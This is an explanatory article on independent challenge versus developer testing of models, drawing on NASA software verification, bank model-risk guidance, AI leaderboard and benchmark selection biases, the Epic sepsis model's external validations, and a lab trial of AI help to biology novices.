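# Independent challenge and developer testing of AI systems: when a separate check is needed and what it must cover

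## What is independent challenge, and how does it differ from developer testing?

Independent challenge is the critical examination of a system, and of the evidence that it works, by competent people who did not build it and have no stake in its approval. Developer testing is the testing that a system's builders run or commission while they build it. The two often use the same methods, such as running the system on unfamiliar data or feeding it strange inputs to see where it breaks. But developers choose their questions mainly to make the system work, while challengers choose theirs to find out whether other people should rely on it.

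The US Air Force began to require independent review of launch software after a rocket failure in the 1960s, and American bank supervisors have asked for something similar since at least 2000. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face the question of whether their systems also need independent review. Their own tests are usually the first evidence about a new system.

### A model that ranks loan applicants

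Suppose a bank wants to rank loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. Its analysts fit a statistical model to records of past loans and get a formula that scores each new applicant. This practice, called credit scoring, already appears among the routine uses of models in *Model Validation* (2000), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States.

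Before anyone lends money on the strength of the score, the analysts test it. They keep some loans out of the fitting and check that the score still separates borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. They also try it on loans from a later year and enter absurdly high and low incomes to see whether it stays sensible. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) calls for this kind of work from developers, including checks of accuracy and stability, tests with extreme inputs, a search for conditions in which the model becomes unreliable, and a written record of the test plans and results. That record, the data records, and the reasons for each design choice make up the developmental evidence, which the developer can show to someone who asks why the model deserves trust.

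Engineers divide the checking of a system into verification and validation. *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes* (Easterbrook, 1996) sums up verification in the usual way, as the question "Are we building the system correctly?", and validation as "Are we building the correct system?" For the loan model, verification would catch a programmer who used an applicant's debt where the specification called for income. Validation would catch a specification that called for predicting default within one year when the bank's loans run for five. Testing against that specification would never expose this mistake, because the software would meet it exactly. Easterbrook regards verification as fairly objective if the documents are precise enough, but validation can be very subjective because someone has to judge how well the system meets a real-world need.

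Not everyone uses these terms as defined here. Bank supervisors use "validation" for the whole review of a model, including the check of its code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, uses "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. In both this sense and the one defined above, verification means comparing something with a written statement about it.

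The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) points out that, strictly speaking, everyone who writes requirements, codes a module or performs a test is doing verification and validation, including the developers. Independence is an additional condition on who does the checking.

In an independent challenge, a second group at the bank, which did not help build the loan model and gains nothing from its launch, reviews the model and the analysts' file. The group reruns some of the tests and asks what the file leaves out. For example, the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so the analysts tested their ranking only on applicants whom earlier loan officers had approved. The group asks how well the model ranks other applicants. The analysts may already have a good answer, but the group must get it in writing and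 test it.

### Where the idea comes from

The older of the practice's two main sources is a rocket failure. On 22 July 1962 NASA launched Mariner 1 towards Venus. The rocket veered off course, and a safety officer destroyed it less than five minutes into the flight. NASA's *Mariner 1* traces the loss to a guidance antenna and a software error: someone had left an overbar, the short line above a symbol, out of an equation. According to *Software Verification and Validation* (Wallace and Fujii, 1989), a report for the US standards agency NIST, the Air Force then began to require independent review of the guidance equations and software for all later mission-critical launches, and the discipline of software verification and validation grew out of that requirement. (The report puts the loss in 1961 and blames a misused hyphen, but NASA's account contradicts both points.) The discipline spread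 to nuclear weapons software, where the Air Force made a certification programme mandatory in 1970, and then to other military systems and nuclear power.

NASA adopted independent checking of software rather late. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the official inquiry named a lack of independent oversight as a significant factor in the accident. Software had not caused it, but according to Easterbrook, two later reviews warned that NASA was repeating many of the same mistakes with software, and recommended independent verification and validation (IV&V) for the shuttle and all future crewed missions. *Adaptive IV&V for Increasingly Complex Software Systems* (Deadrick, 2022) dates the agency's permanent programme to 1993. Easterbrook puts the cost of the independent work on shuttle software at about $3.2 million a year, when a single mission cost around $700 million.

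The second source is bank supervision. By 2000 the OCC had seen several cases in which bankers relied on wrong estimates of prices or exposures, or read too much into a model's results, with serious consequences for their banks' profits and reputations. It told banks that the people who validate a model should be as independent as possible from the people who build it. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, extended this advice to the whole life of a model and centred it on what they called "effective challenge".

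The Federal Reserve's letter *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, defines effective challenge as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. Such challenge depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence". The Federal Reserve and OCC explain all three in the full guidance, which the letter introduced. Incentives are stronger when challengers are more separate from the model's development and when pay and corporate culture support criticism. Competence means the technical knowledge to analyse and criticise a model. Influence comes from explicit authority, rank and the backing of senior managers, and without it a correct finding may not lead to any change.

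On 17 April 2026 three agencies replaced this guidance with a shorter text, SR 26-2, issued under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new definition, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls for "critical analysis conducted by objective experts" who have appropriate expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

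Expertise and standing are close to the old competence and influence. The change from incentives to independence matters more. In 2011 the agencies treated separation from the developers as one way to give challengers the right incentives, alongside pay and culture, and wrote that independence "is not an end in itself". The 2026 definition makes independence a separate condition and drops the remarks about pay and culture. The older wording more plainly covers a reviewer in a separate department whose bonus rises when the model launches. The new text is not binding, and it excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy). Its definition therefore covers the loan model but not a chatbot that talks to the applicants, although the agencies still expect banks to find suitable controls for such tools.

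### Who can be the challenger

The cheapest challenger is usually a separate team inside the developer's own organisation. The OCC observed that large banks with several modelling groups can often find one in house. According to the National Research Council, internal reviewers are more likely to know the system already, so they learn faster and cost less. But they share an employer and a culture with the developers, and may overlook the same problems.

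The customer can also provide independent challenge. The US Navy had one naval laboratory write the software for its Trident submarines and another check it. A bank that buys its loan model from a vendor is also a customer. The OCC warned such banks not to assume that a commercial product had already "met the market test", because banks that validated vendor models properly often found material errors in the processing. Validation can be difficult, however, because a vendor may refuse to hand over its code or data. Not every user of a model is a good critic of it, either. The Federal Reserve and OCC noted that users seldom dispute results that work to their advantage. For example, a loan department with sales targets has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many people.

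Customers often pay an outside firm to check a developer's work, and the firm then answers to the customer. NASA, for example, hired two contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, to examine shuttle software that other contractors had written. AI developers commonly hire the outside firm themselves, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. An outside test is closer to developer testing if the developer both commissions it and decides what it covers.

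Non-profit evaluators such as METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, have become another option for AI. Brundage and colleagues want a profession of private auditors, some for-profit and some not, with deep access to confidential information. Several of these researchers work for METR and other organisations that assess AI systems, so they have a stake in the proposal and more practical experience of such work than most.

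Public bodies also act as challengers. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and, according to the same source, found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Neither is a regulator with the power to license models. Bank regulators do have power over banks, but they mostly leave the challenge to the bank and then review how well the bank did it. The closing slides of an OCC workshop, *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models*, describe reviewing models and their validation as part of normal supervision.

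### How the two activities compare

| | Developer testing | Independent challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Make the system work as intended | Judge whether others should rely on it for a given use |
| Scope | Mainly the system as specified, in conditions the team expects | The system, its specification, its intended use and the developer's own tests |
| Depth | Detailed, with full access to code, data and design history | Varies with access and with materiality (how much depends on the system) |
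| Authority | The team can change the system directly | The challenger can question developers, take findings to their superiors and press for changes or limits on use |
| What it produces | A working system and developmental evidence | Errors, limitations, conditions of use and a judgement on the evidence |

Real cases don't always fit these columns. Good developers question their own specifications, and some challengers only skim the documents. Challenge also differs from quality assurance and internal audit. Quality assurance staff mainly check that a team followed its standards and procedures, and a bank's internal auditors check that its validators followed theirs, so a loan model could pass both checks and still rank people badly.

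### Why challenge does not replace developer testing

A challenger normally starts from the developer's work. Easterbrook describes a case from the International Space Station in which the developer had written rules in ordinary English for how a controller should recover from communication errors. The independent analysts found the sentences too tangled to interpret with confidence, so they rewrote them as a logic table, turned the table into a formal model and checked it with a software tool. They found a significant number of situations in which the rules called for more than one recovery action, because the developer had assumed, without saying so, that the software would apply the rules in the order the document listed them. The analysts recommended that the developer use similar tables, but as a matter of practice they never supplied their own version as a replacement, which might have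 drawn them into development and left them reviewing their own work.

The analysts could not have done their work without the developer's document. Developers usually know a system better than anyone else, including which designs they tried and abandoned. The Federal Reserve and OCC call the developer an important source of information, but not an objective one or one to rely on alone. They accept that developers and users may be the best people to do some validation work, as long as an independent party reviews it critically and adds its own checks. For the loan model, the analysts might compare last year's scores with actual repayments, and the second group would then examine how they made the comparison and repeat part of it.

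Brundage and colleagues describe the same dependence at AI companies. A company can draw on inside access when it describes its system, but it has a conflict of interest. Outsiders may have no such conflict, but they often see too little to assess the risk. Brundage and colleagues therefore present auditing as a complement to a company's internal safety work and to regulation.

The National Research Council concluded that verification and validation was valuable more for the interaction between checkers and developers than for the number of faults it listed. The Air Force told the committee that independent teams had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and that the mere presence of a capable team gave developers a reason to work more carefully. The Air Force had also found that the further the checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the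 people who could fix the software.

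## Why can a developer's own tests mislead, even when the developer is honest?

A developer can report its test results accurately and still give people too high an opinion of a system. The tests may rest on the same assumptions as the design, or use data from the same source as the training data. The team may have used its test set to choose among versions. Readers are more likely to see good results than bad ones, and deadlines and pay give the team an incentive to pass the system.

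### The tests share the design's assumptions

Designers have to make assumptions about the conditions in which a system will operate. When the same people write the tests, they mostly test the conditions they thought of while designing. If they overlooked something, the design doesn't handle it and no test covers it, so the system passes.

Suppose the analysts who built the bank's loan model assumed that applicants state their incomes truthfully. They fitted and tested the model on stated incomes, and it ranked applicants well because few of them had lied. Then loan brokers learn which incomes get approved and coach their clients to claim them. The analysts' tests did not reveal this risk, and ten times as many tests of the same kind would only have made the analysts more confident in the model.

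The problem gets worse when a team must estimate outcomes it never observed. Say the bank wants to choose the most profitable interest rate for each customer. Its records show how customers repaid at the rates they were charged, but not how they would have repaid at other rates. So the analysts fit a model that predicts profit at every rate, pick the best rate for each customer, and report the total predicted profit as the benefit. Some predictions are too high by chance, and picking the highest prediction for each customer tends to select those.

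Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found that this kind of evaluation can show stable gains of around 60% when the true effect is zero. This happened even when the evaluation combined the usual safeguards of random assignment in the historical data, an accurate and well-specified model, and separate data for choosing and evaluating. Published work reports improvements of 22–75%, so a reader can't tell from the size of a gain whether it is real.

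### The test data come from the same source as the training data

A bank's analysts can detect whether a model has merely memorised its training cases by testing it on loans they kept out of the fitting. But if they picked those loans at random, the loans come from the same places and years as the rest and were collected in the same way. If all the bank's records date from years of low unemployment, the model may learn that a short job history hardly matters, because people who lost a job soon found another. The reserved loans will show the same pattern, so testing on them won't reveal the mistake. Testing on loans from a later year will reveal it only if unemployment had risen by then.

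In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a chatbot's test score can change when its training data comes from the same source as the test. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They trained three copies of one model identically except that Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the same site, another AI model compared the copies' answers with those of a small Meta model, and the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from a different source, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

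A developer who looked only at ArenaHard would have seen the win rate double and missed the slight dip in exam scores. However, a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure conversation, and the training may have improved the model's answers to other people's questions too. LMArena, the site's operator, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen in live voting. That is fair as a defence of the ranking, but developers run many of their own tests on similar fixed sets. Live questions also repeat. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions their models received in December 2024 came back word for word in January.

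### The same test set chooses the version

Suppose a team has twenty versions of a system, each with a true accuracy of 80%. The team scores each version on 1,000 test cases, keeps the one with the highest score and reports that score.

Suppose a team tests twenty versions of a system, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on 1,000 cases and reports the highest score. Each score depends partly on which cases happened to be in the test. The standard error, which measures this chance variation, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so a single version will score between 78.7% and 81.3% about two-thirds of the time. If the scoring errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores will be on average 1.87 standard errors, or about 2.4 points, above the true value. The team will therefore typically report about 82.4% for a system whose accuracy is 80%. A version picked in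 advance would score that high only about 3% of the time.

Testing the winning version on a fresh sample of 1,000 cases removes the bias. Its luck does not carry over to the new cases, so its score on them will average 80%. Without a fresh sample, the bias grows slowly with the number of versions, reaching about 3.2 points for a hundred versions. Using four times as many cases halves the bias.

The assumption of independent errors often fails, because teams usually score all their versions on the same cases. An unusually hard set lowers every score together, so it has little effect on which version wins. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls from 2.4 points to about 1.7. The excess also shrinks if some versions are better than others, because part of the winner's lead then reflects a real difference.

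Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how large the effect is in practice, using a method that allows for correlated errors. They randomly split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) in half, picked the top model on one half and rescored it on the other, repeating this 200 times per benchmark. On average, the top model scored 2.38 points higher on the half used to select it. The bias is smaller on full benchmarks because they have twice as many tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which the researchers compared 173 systems, they estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in this benchmark's record score in 2025 were smaller than that.

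### Private testing on a public chatbot ranking

Chatbot Arena publicly ranks AI models by its visitors' votes, and AI companies advertise the ranking and journalists quote it. Singh and colleagues examined two million of its contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,864 contests themselves in early 2025, asking each unnamed model who had made it.

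*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that providers could enter several unreleased variants, see the scores privately and publish only one. Meta had 27 private variants on the main ranking before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had ten. These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' responses about themselves. According to the paper's conference abstract, the model released after 27 private tests took second place.

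The researchers simulated how much this could help a provider and found that testing 20 different variants raised the best score by about 50 points. They also tried it on the real site, where two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

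LMArena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every provider. It said the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so they gave no evidence of a real difference. The company also rejected a claimed boost of 100 points, which still appears in the paper's summary of findings, because the figure depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It estimated that a provider that tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

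Much of this disagreement comes from not separating luck from real differences between the variants. If all the variants are equally good, any gain is luck, and Singh and colleagues' formula puts it at about 18 points for 50 variants. The formula is approximate, and the exact average is about 14. If the variants differ, the provider also finds out which one voters like best. In the researchers' worked example, where the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the gain is about 56 points, but luck accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. LMArena is therefore right that most of a large gain would reflect a real preference among voters.

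Even so, its point about overlapping margins doesn't answer the complaint. A provider that may publish the higher of two scores benefits from the random variation those margins describe, an advantage that a rival with a single entry doesn't have. Voters' preferences also aren't the same as general quality. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the operator as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its ranked Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

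The operator's remedy was to wait for new votes. In May 2025 LMArena (2025) began to mark a score as provisional if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel before release. The label stayed until the published model had received 2,000 new votes. Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies a similar label to every model that was tested anonymously. Providers may still test several variants privately.

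### Favourable results are more likely to be reported

A team that runs dozens of tests has room for only a few in its launch announcement, and it naturally picks those that show what the system does well. Suppose a change meant to make a chatbot safer has no effect, and the team runs ten independent tests of it, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one test shows an improvement is about 40%. If the team reports only that test, readers see an accurately reported result but don't know about the other nine.

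A developer's choice of comparisons can also mislead. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. In 22 of them, the developers had copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, so readers could mistake a difference in testing conditions for a difference between models. Only eight of the 40 reports included any evaluation by a third party.

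Test settings can greatly change a model's score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 5,079 published results on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and found that 98% lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. For Llama 3.2, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% and another 61.8%. Outsiders produced most of these results, so developers are not the only ones who leave out their settings. But a developer that can choose its test settings can make its model look good without reporting a false figure.

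Medicine has studied this problem for much longer. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored ones would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second. They had only four papers on harmful effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference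 there.

The industry studies did as well as the others on standard checks of method, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). The reviewers concluded that the bias comes from something those checks do not measure. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the routes they had in mind, including how a sponsor frames the question, designs the study, analyses the data and words the conclusions. For example, a company might compare its drug with a weak rival. Conclusions matched results less often in industry studies (a ratio of 0.83), which is some direct evidence of bias in the wording.

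Part of the gap could arise without bias if companies mainly pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. The review compared existing studies and could not assign sponsors at random, so it cannot fully separate this explanation from bias. The same limitation applies to the more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Results may also be favourable more often in highly cited trials than in others.

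### Deadlines and pay reward a pass

When a system fails a test just before a launch, someone checks whether the test was faulty, and often it was, but people rarely look for faults in a test the system passes. Each decision is reasonable, but as a result the team corrects errors that count against the system and leaves those that favour it.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. A system that isn't good enough might have a 10% chance of passing its final test by luck. If the team may try twice more on new cases after a failure, the chance of at least one pass rises to 27%. New cases don't prevent this, because the team stops as soon as the system passes.

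A bonus that depends on the launch adds to the pressure. The drug trials suggest that money can sway even methodical research, but they concern company sponsorship of studies and don't isolate the effect of a tester's bonus or a launch date.

### What a developer can fix alone

Reusing test sets is the easiest of these problems to fix internally. The developer can set aside cases that nobody building the system may see, and use them once, after choosing the final version. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, recommend a version of this for teams whose software tries many prompts automatically. The team finalizes its shortlist when the search ends, then scores it on separate cases. Reserved cases lose their value if the team sees the results, repairs the system and tests on the same cases again, so a developer that releases often needs a steady supply of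 new ones.

Preregistration is a remedy for selective reporting. Before testing, the developer writes down which tests it will run, the settings and the pass mark, and commits to reporting every result. If the plan also limits the number of attempts, it deals with reruns under deadline pressure.

An honest developer can do all this without help, and its figures will be as accurate as an outsider's. But other people can't see whether the test set stayed sealed or whether the plan came first. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that even sophisticated testing can't remove this limit, because the developer is evaluating itself. They lock the core of their own test set before each run and never publish it, so that AI companies can't tune their models to it. Several of them work for Forum AI, which builds such evaluations and would benefit if others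 accepted the argument.

A separate internal test team is less exposed to pressure from pay and deadlines, provided that its bonuses don't depend on the launch and its manager isn't in charge of the product. Senior managers who want to launch on time can still overrule it. The team is also less likely to share the developers' assumptions, because its members did not make the design choices. An outsider is needed to question beliefs that the whole company holds, though some are so common that an outsider will hold them too.

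A developer can fix the source of its test data only if it can get suitable data from elsewhere. A bank might buy repayment records from another region. But the most useful data often belong to other lenders or hospitals, which may not share them with a company that wants to sell them something. Those lenders or hospitals then have to run the test themselves. Only an outsider can remove the pressure from the company's leaders, though a testing firm that hopes for the developer's next contract feels some of it too.

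## What has separate testing found that developers missed?

Separate tests have found serious weaknesses in systems that developers had presented as accurate, but they have also confirmed developers' figures. Both happened in the best-documented case, a model that American hospitals use to predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Outside testers found the first version much weaker than its developer had reported, and later found the second version about as good as reported.

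### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that reads each patient's record every 15 minutes and scores the patient's risk of sepsis. Hospitals can have the software alert staff when the score reaches a chosen threshold, so that treatment starts sooner. Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

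Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, then carried out what they described as the first independent validation. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), looked back at 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

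The researchers measured how well the score separated patients with sepsis from the rest, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. At Michigan the AUC was 0.63. It was between 0.76 and 0.83 in Epic's internal documents and in data Epic had reported with other health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

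At Michigan Medicine's alert threshold, the model flagged patients in 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, and staff who get that many false alarms may start to ignore them. The model also added little to what clinicians already knew. Of the patients it flagged, 183, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly.

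Epic replied that the researchers had used a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it missed at the low one. The AUC would have stayed the same because it is calculated across all thresholds. Epic also told Jercich that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Whether that benefit justifies the other alerts depends on how a hospital weighs a missed case against a false alarm.

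Epic and the Michigan researchers also counted different patients as having sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, while the researchers used public health surveillance criteria and diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", but that billing codes alone gave an imprecise definition with little clinical meaning. Epic may therefore have calculated its figure correctly but still told hospitals little about the patients they wanted to find.

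### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals train it on their own past patients before they switch it on. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems on 227,091 patient encounters, including emergency visits. Epic staff had told them in an online meeting that the AUC at the company's three test sites was between 0.83 and 0.86. The researchers found AUCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92.

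This confirmation is weakened because clinicians at the four health systems could see the new alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the researchers included those orders in their definition of sepsis, so some alerts may have helped create the cases they predicted. A large effect is unlikely, since recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch.

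Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by storing the second version's scores without showing them to clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham group, the AUC was 0.89 on the same published definition of sepsis. Two outside teams have now found the second version at least roughly as good as Epic said.

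Wong and colleagues also measured things that Epic's AUC doesn't show, including the threshold at which each health system would catch 60% of its sepsis cases. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients than it expected. At these thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases began during that time. Hospitals need such figures to plan their staffing.

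Epic reported in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, that more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

### A different tester or different patients?

The Michigan researchers used different patients and a different definition of sepsis from Epic's, and either change could account for much of the gap between their 0.63 and Epic's 0.76 to 0.83. The gap therefore can't be attributed solely to who ran the test.

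The 2026 study gives some idea of how much, because Wong and colleagues also ran the first version on their new patients, using one method and one definition throughout. Its AUC was 0.65 at one health system and 0.84 at another. The 0.19 difference is about as large as the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an even wider range for earlier external validations of the first version, from 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which matches the top of Epic's own range.

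This is partly because hospitals treat different patients. The first version did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In a very sick patient, abnormal readings can have many causes besides sepsis.

The same effect appears within the silent test of the second version. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, almost none of whom had sepsis. These people are easy to tell apart from septic patients, so including them raises the AUC. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, against 0.89 overall.

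The result also changed with the definition of sepsis. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.85 under a definition for public health surveillance, 0.89 under one common in research, and 0.94 under one based on hospital quality reporting. A developer or an outside tester could honestly report any of these figures.

| Version | Who tested it | Patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Epic, partly with other health systems | Several health systems | 0.76–0.83 |
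| First | Wong, Otles and colleagues | Hospital stays at Michigan Medicine | 0.63 |
| First | Wong and colleagues (2026) | Four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second | Epic | Three test sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Second | Wong and colleagues (2026) | Four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |
| Second | Dutta and colleagues | Nine hospitals in one group | 0.85–0.94, depending on the definition |

Other medical models have the same problem. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review of AI for detecting and treating sepsis, warns that many models with high accuracy in research perform inconsistently in practice, because hospitals differ in their patients, working practices and data quality. This is a good reason to test a model wherever people will use it, whoever does the testing. A developer with access to Michigan's records could have found the same weakness.

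Published failures are also a selected sample. A leading medical journal will publish a hospital's finding of 0.63 when the vendor promised at least 0.76, but a hospital that measures 0.80 has much less to report. According to Wong and colleagues, health systems also commonly install such tools without validating them locally. The published cases therefore cannot show how often developers' figures are wrong.

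Isolating the effect of independence would require a developer and an outsider to test the same system for the same use, each without seeing the other's results. None of the sepsis studies did this. Using the same patients and the same definition of sepsis would remove the differences that make the studies' figures hard to compare, but it would also stop the outsider from questioning the definition, which was one of the most useful things the Michigan researchers did.

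### Independent checks of NASA's software

The Air Force's experience suggests that independent verification and validation finds real faults in software, but it has been harder to determine how many the developers would have missed and what finding them was worth.

NASA's *ROI Example* shows how people usually calculate the return on investment (ROI) of independent testing. In its hypothetical software release, there are 100 faults, each of which costs $1,000 to fix if found in testing and $10,000 if found during a mission. Developers find 75 of them. Without independent testing, the other 25 appear during the mission, and repairs cost a total of $325,000. If independent testers find 15 more, the total falls to $190,000, which saves $135,000 minus the cost of the independent testing.

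The page calls these numbers hypothetical, and the result depends heavily on them. If a fault in operation cost only twice as much to fix as one found in testing, the same 15 discoveries would save $15,000. The calculation also assumes that all 15 faults would have caused trouble later, which a study of independent testing would need to check.

Real estimates vary just as much. Conference slides published by NASA put the usual cost of quality assurance and independent verification at 5% to 10% of an information technology project. They cite a 2008 NASA study that found returns of 1.5 to 12 times the money spent. The study team could not identify a common way to calculate the return, and even case studies that used the same method produced different values.

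The highest figures deserve the most suspicion. *Rocket science and big money*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, explains how NASA calculated the $1.6 billion benefit it claimed for its independent verification programme. NASA took the $19 million it had spent on the programme in 2006, which covered only staff costs, and multiplied it by a supposed return of 83 to 1. The claimed benefit would have doubled if NASA had spent twice as much, so it is weak evidence of what the checkers found that year.

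Each year NASA's Office of the Chief Engineer selects software projects for independent checking, choosing those that are most likely to fail and whose failure could have the worst consequences, according to SpaceRef's *NASA OIG*, which reports on a review by the agency's inspector general. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget. But independent teams will probably find more serious faults in these projects than they would in ordinary software, so a company can't use their record to predict what checking a routine product would find.

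Even counting faults is difficult. NASA released 22 versions of the space shuttle's flight software between the 1970s and 1999, each with changes for the next mission. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) studied the independent verification of this software and concluded that some of the usual measures of finding and repairing defects don't apply to a system with so many releases. For example, a fault found in the tenth version may date from the first version or from the latest changes.

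A controlled experiment would avoid some of these problems, and NASA's Langley Research Center paid for one in the 1990s. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) describes two groups of developers who each had to produce a piece of software, only one of them with an independent verification team. The researchers wanted to see whether independent verification finds faults earlier, shortens repairs and makes software sturdier, as its supporters say. This is closer to the comparison that the sepsis studies lack. But with only one group on each side, any difference might come from the programmers' skill, and ruling that out would take many pairs of groups.

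### A laboratory trial of help from AI

A separate test can also suggest that a danger is smaller than people feared. AI models answer many written questions about biology better than experts do, so researchers and officials worry that a chatbot could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. A written test can't show whether someone who reads a good answer can then do the lab work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no experience of such work and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that mimic the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous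 requests.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI may still have helped people in the trial. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), though chance could explain that difference too, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made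 success 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.6). The results fit a modest benefit better than a large one, and they concern models that companies have since replaced with much stronger ones.

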